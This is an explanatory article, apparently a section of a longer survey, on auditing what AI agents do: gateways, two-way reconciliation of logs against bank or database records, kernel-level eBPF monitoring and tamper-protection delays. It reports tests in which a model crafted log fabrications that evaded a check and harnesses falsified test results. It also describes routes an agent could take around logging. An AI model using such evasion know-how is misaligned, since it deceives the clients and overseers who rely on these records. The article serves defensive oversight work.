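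The researchers also asked a model that knew the rules to add fabrications that would escape detection. Newly written text never escaped detection, but all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence got past the original check. A one-line repair to a stricter version of the check stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but caused a few more false alarms.

These tests mostly cover omissions from the harness's record that an outside ledger could reveal. They don't measure how often an agent could act by a route that avoids both records, which is the harder problem for the client.

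The paper does contain good evidence that records go missing by accident. In 28 runs of SWE-agent, another coding harness, with no injected faults, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model requested. SWE-agent had refused almost all of them, usually because the model sent several at once or included an unexpected argument, and had saved neither the request nor the refusal. These were attempts rather than completed actions, but an action log should include attempts too.

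### A gateway that actions must pass

The most direct remedy is to route important actions through a gateway that the agent's operator doesn't control. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request and attaches identifiers for the agent and the delegated task. The gateway then classifies the operation under a standard category, such as "read" or "share", and writes a record that includes the outcome. An auditor can use the identifiers to match this record with the agent's own. In the purchasing example, the client could run the gateway that releases payments.

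A gateway misses anything that goes around it, such as a payment with a stored card or a message from a second email account. Dai and colleagues blocked such routes in their GPT-5.5 tests by confining each harness to a network compartment whose only exit was the logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. The service firm could do the same, but the client would still need a reason to believe the firm wasn't running another copy of the agent elsewhere.

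A gateway may also record an action without the details needed to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data. Similarly, if a gateway recorded an order without its amount, the client could not use that record to check the spending limit.

### Reconciliation in both directions

A second record is useful only if someone compares it with the first, and the comparison has to run in both directions. Looking for each logged payment on the bank statement can expose invented entries, and looking for each bank payment in the log can expose missing ones. Doğru defines five outcomes for a similar comparison between a gateway's access records and a database's activity counters. Applied to payments, they might look like this:

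| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Match | Record 6 and the bank statement show the same payment |
| Activity without a record | The bank lists a second payment that isn't in the log |
| Record without activity | The log lists a payment that isn't on the statement |
| Excluded | A stated rule removes the bank's monthly fee from the comparison |
| Indeterminate | The bank dates a payment 30 June, but the log dates it 1 July |

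A record may be missing because logging failed, so Doğru forbids presenting unrecorded activity as proof of a breach or of intent. Even small clock differences can cause false accusations. In one measured case, a three-second difference made an access look unrecorded by placing its record outside the period under review. The draft now classifies such cases as indeterminate.

Some unlogged actions go undetected because the matching is loose. One request can produce several database queries, so Doğru matches records to tables instead of counting queries. If the log has one record of access to a customer table, any number of unlogged queries to that table in the same period can therefore go undetected. A client who matched payments only by supplier would have the same problem, since one logged order could conceal an unlogged order from the same supplier.

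The operator can also write an exclusion rule that removes the activity an auditor is looking for. Doğru requires the report to count the excluded items and name the rule behind each, but this doesn't show that the rule was justified. If one firm runs both the gateway and the database, it can suppress the records from both. And if an action bypassed both, comparing their records won't reveal it.

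### Logging below the agent

The operating system can provide another record. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which safely runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel, to observe encrypted network communication and the system calls that programs use to open files or start other programs. It doesn't rely on the agent's software to report anything, so it can reveal a script that the agent ran without logging it.

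Dai and colleagues changed a harness so that a failed software test appeared as a pass both to the model and in the log. The record of model traffic contained the same false result, so it could not reveal the change. But the operating system's record included the test program's exit code, a number indicating success or failure. This record revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change, and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

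Exit codes don't show everything a program printed, so a harness could alter the printed output without changing the exit code. Zhang points out that system calls are hard to connect to an agent's actions, because opening a file or sending data could be part of many different tasks. An administrator can silently edit ordinary Linux audit logs, so the firm would have to send them elsewhere promptly for the client to trust them.

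Monitoring one machine also misses actions on others. If the agent asks a remote service to place orders every Monday, the local operating system may record the first request but none of the later orders. It records nothing if the firm runs the agent on a different server.

### The delay before a record is protected

An operating system can observe an event and still lose the record of it. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, explains that Linux places new log messages in a queue before separate logging software protects them against tampering. The delay grows when the machine is busy. An intruder who gains full control during the delay can alter a message before it is protected, and a later hash chain or checkpoint will cover the altered version. Protecting each message inside the kernel before it enters the queue closes much of this gap.

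Agent software can have a similar gap between an action and its signed record. If the purchasing agent's software pays a supplier and crashes before writing the record, the payment will be missing from the log even though nobody removed anything. If the software signed a record of the attempt before releasing the payment and a record of the outcome afterwards, there would at least be evidence that the agent had tried to pay.
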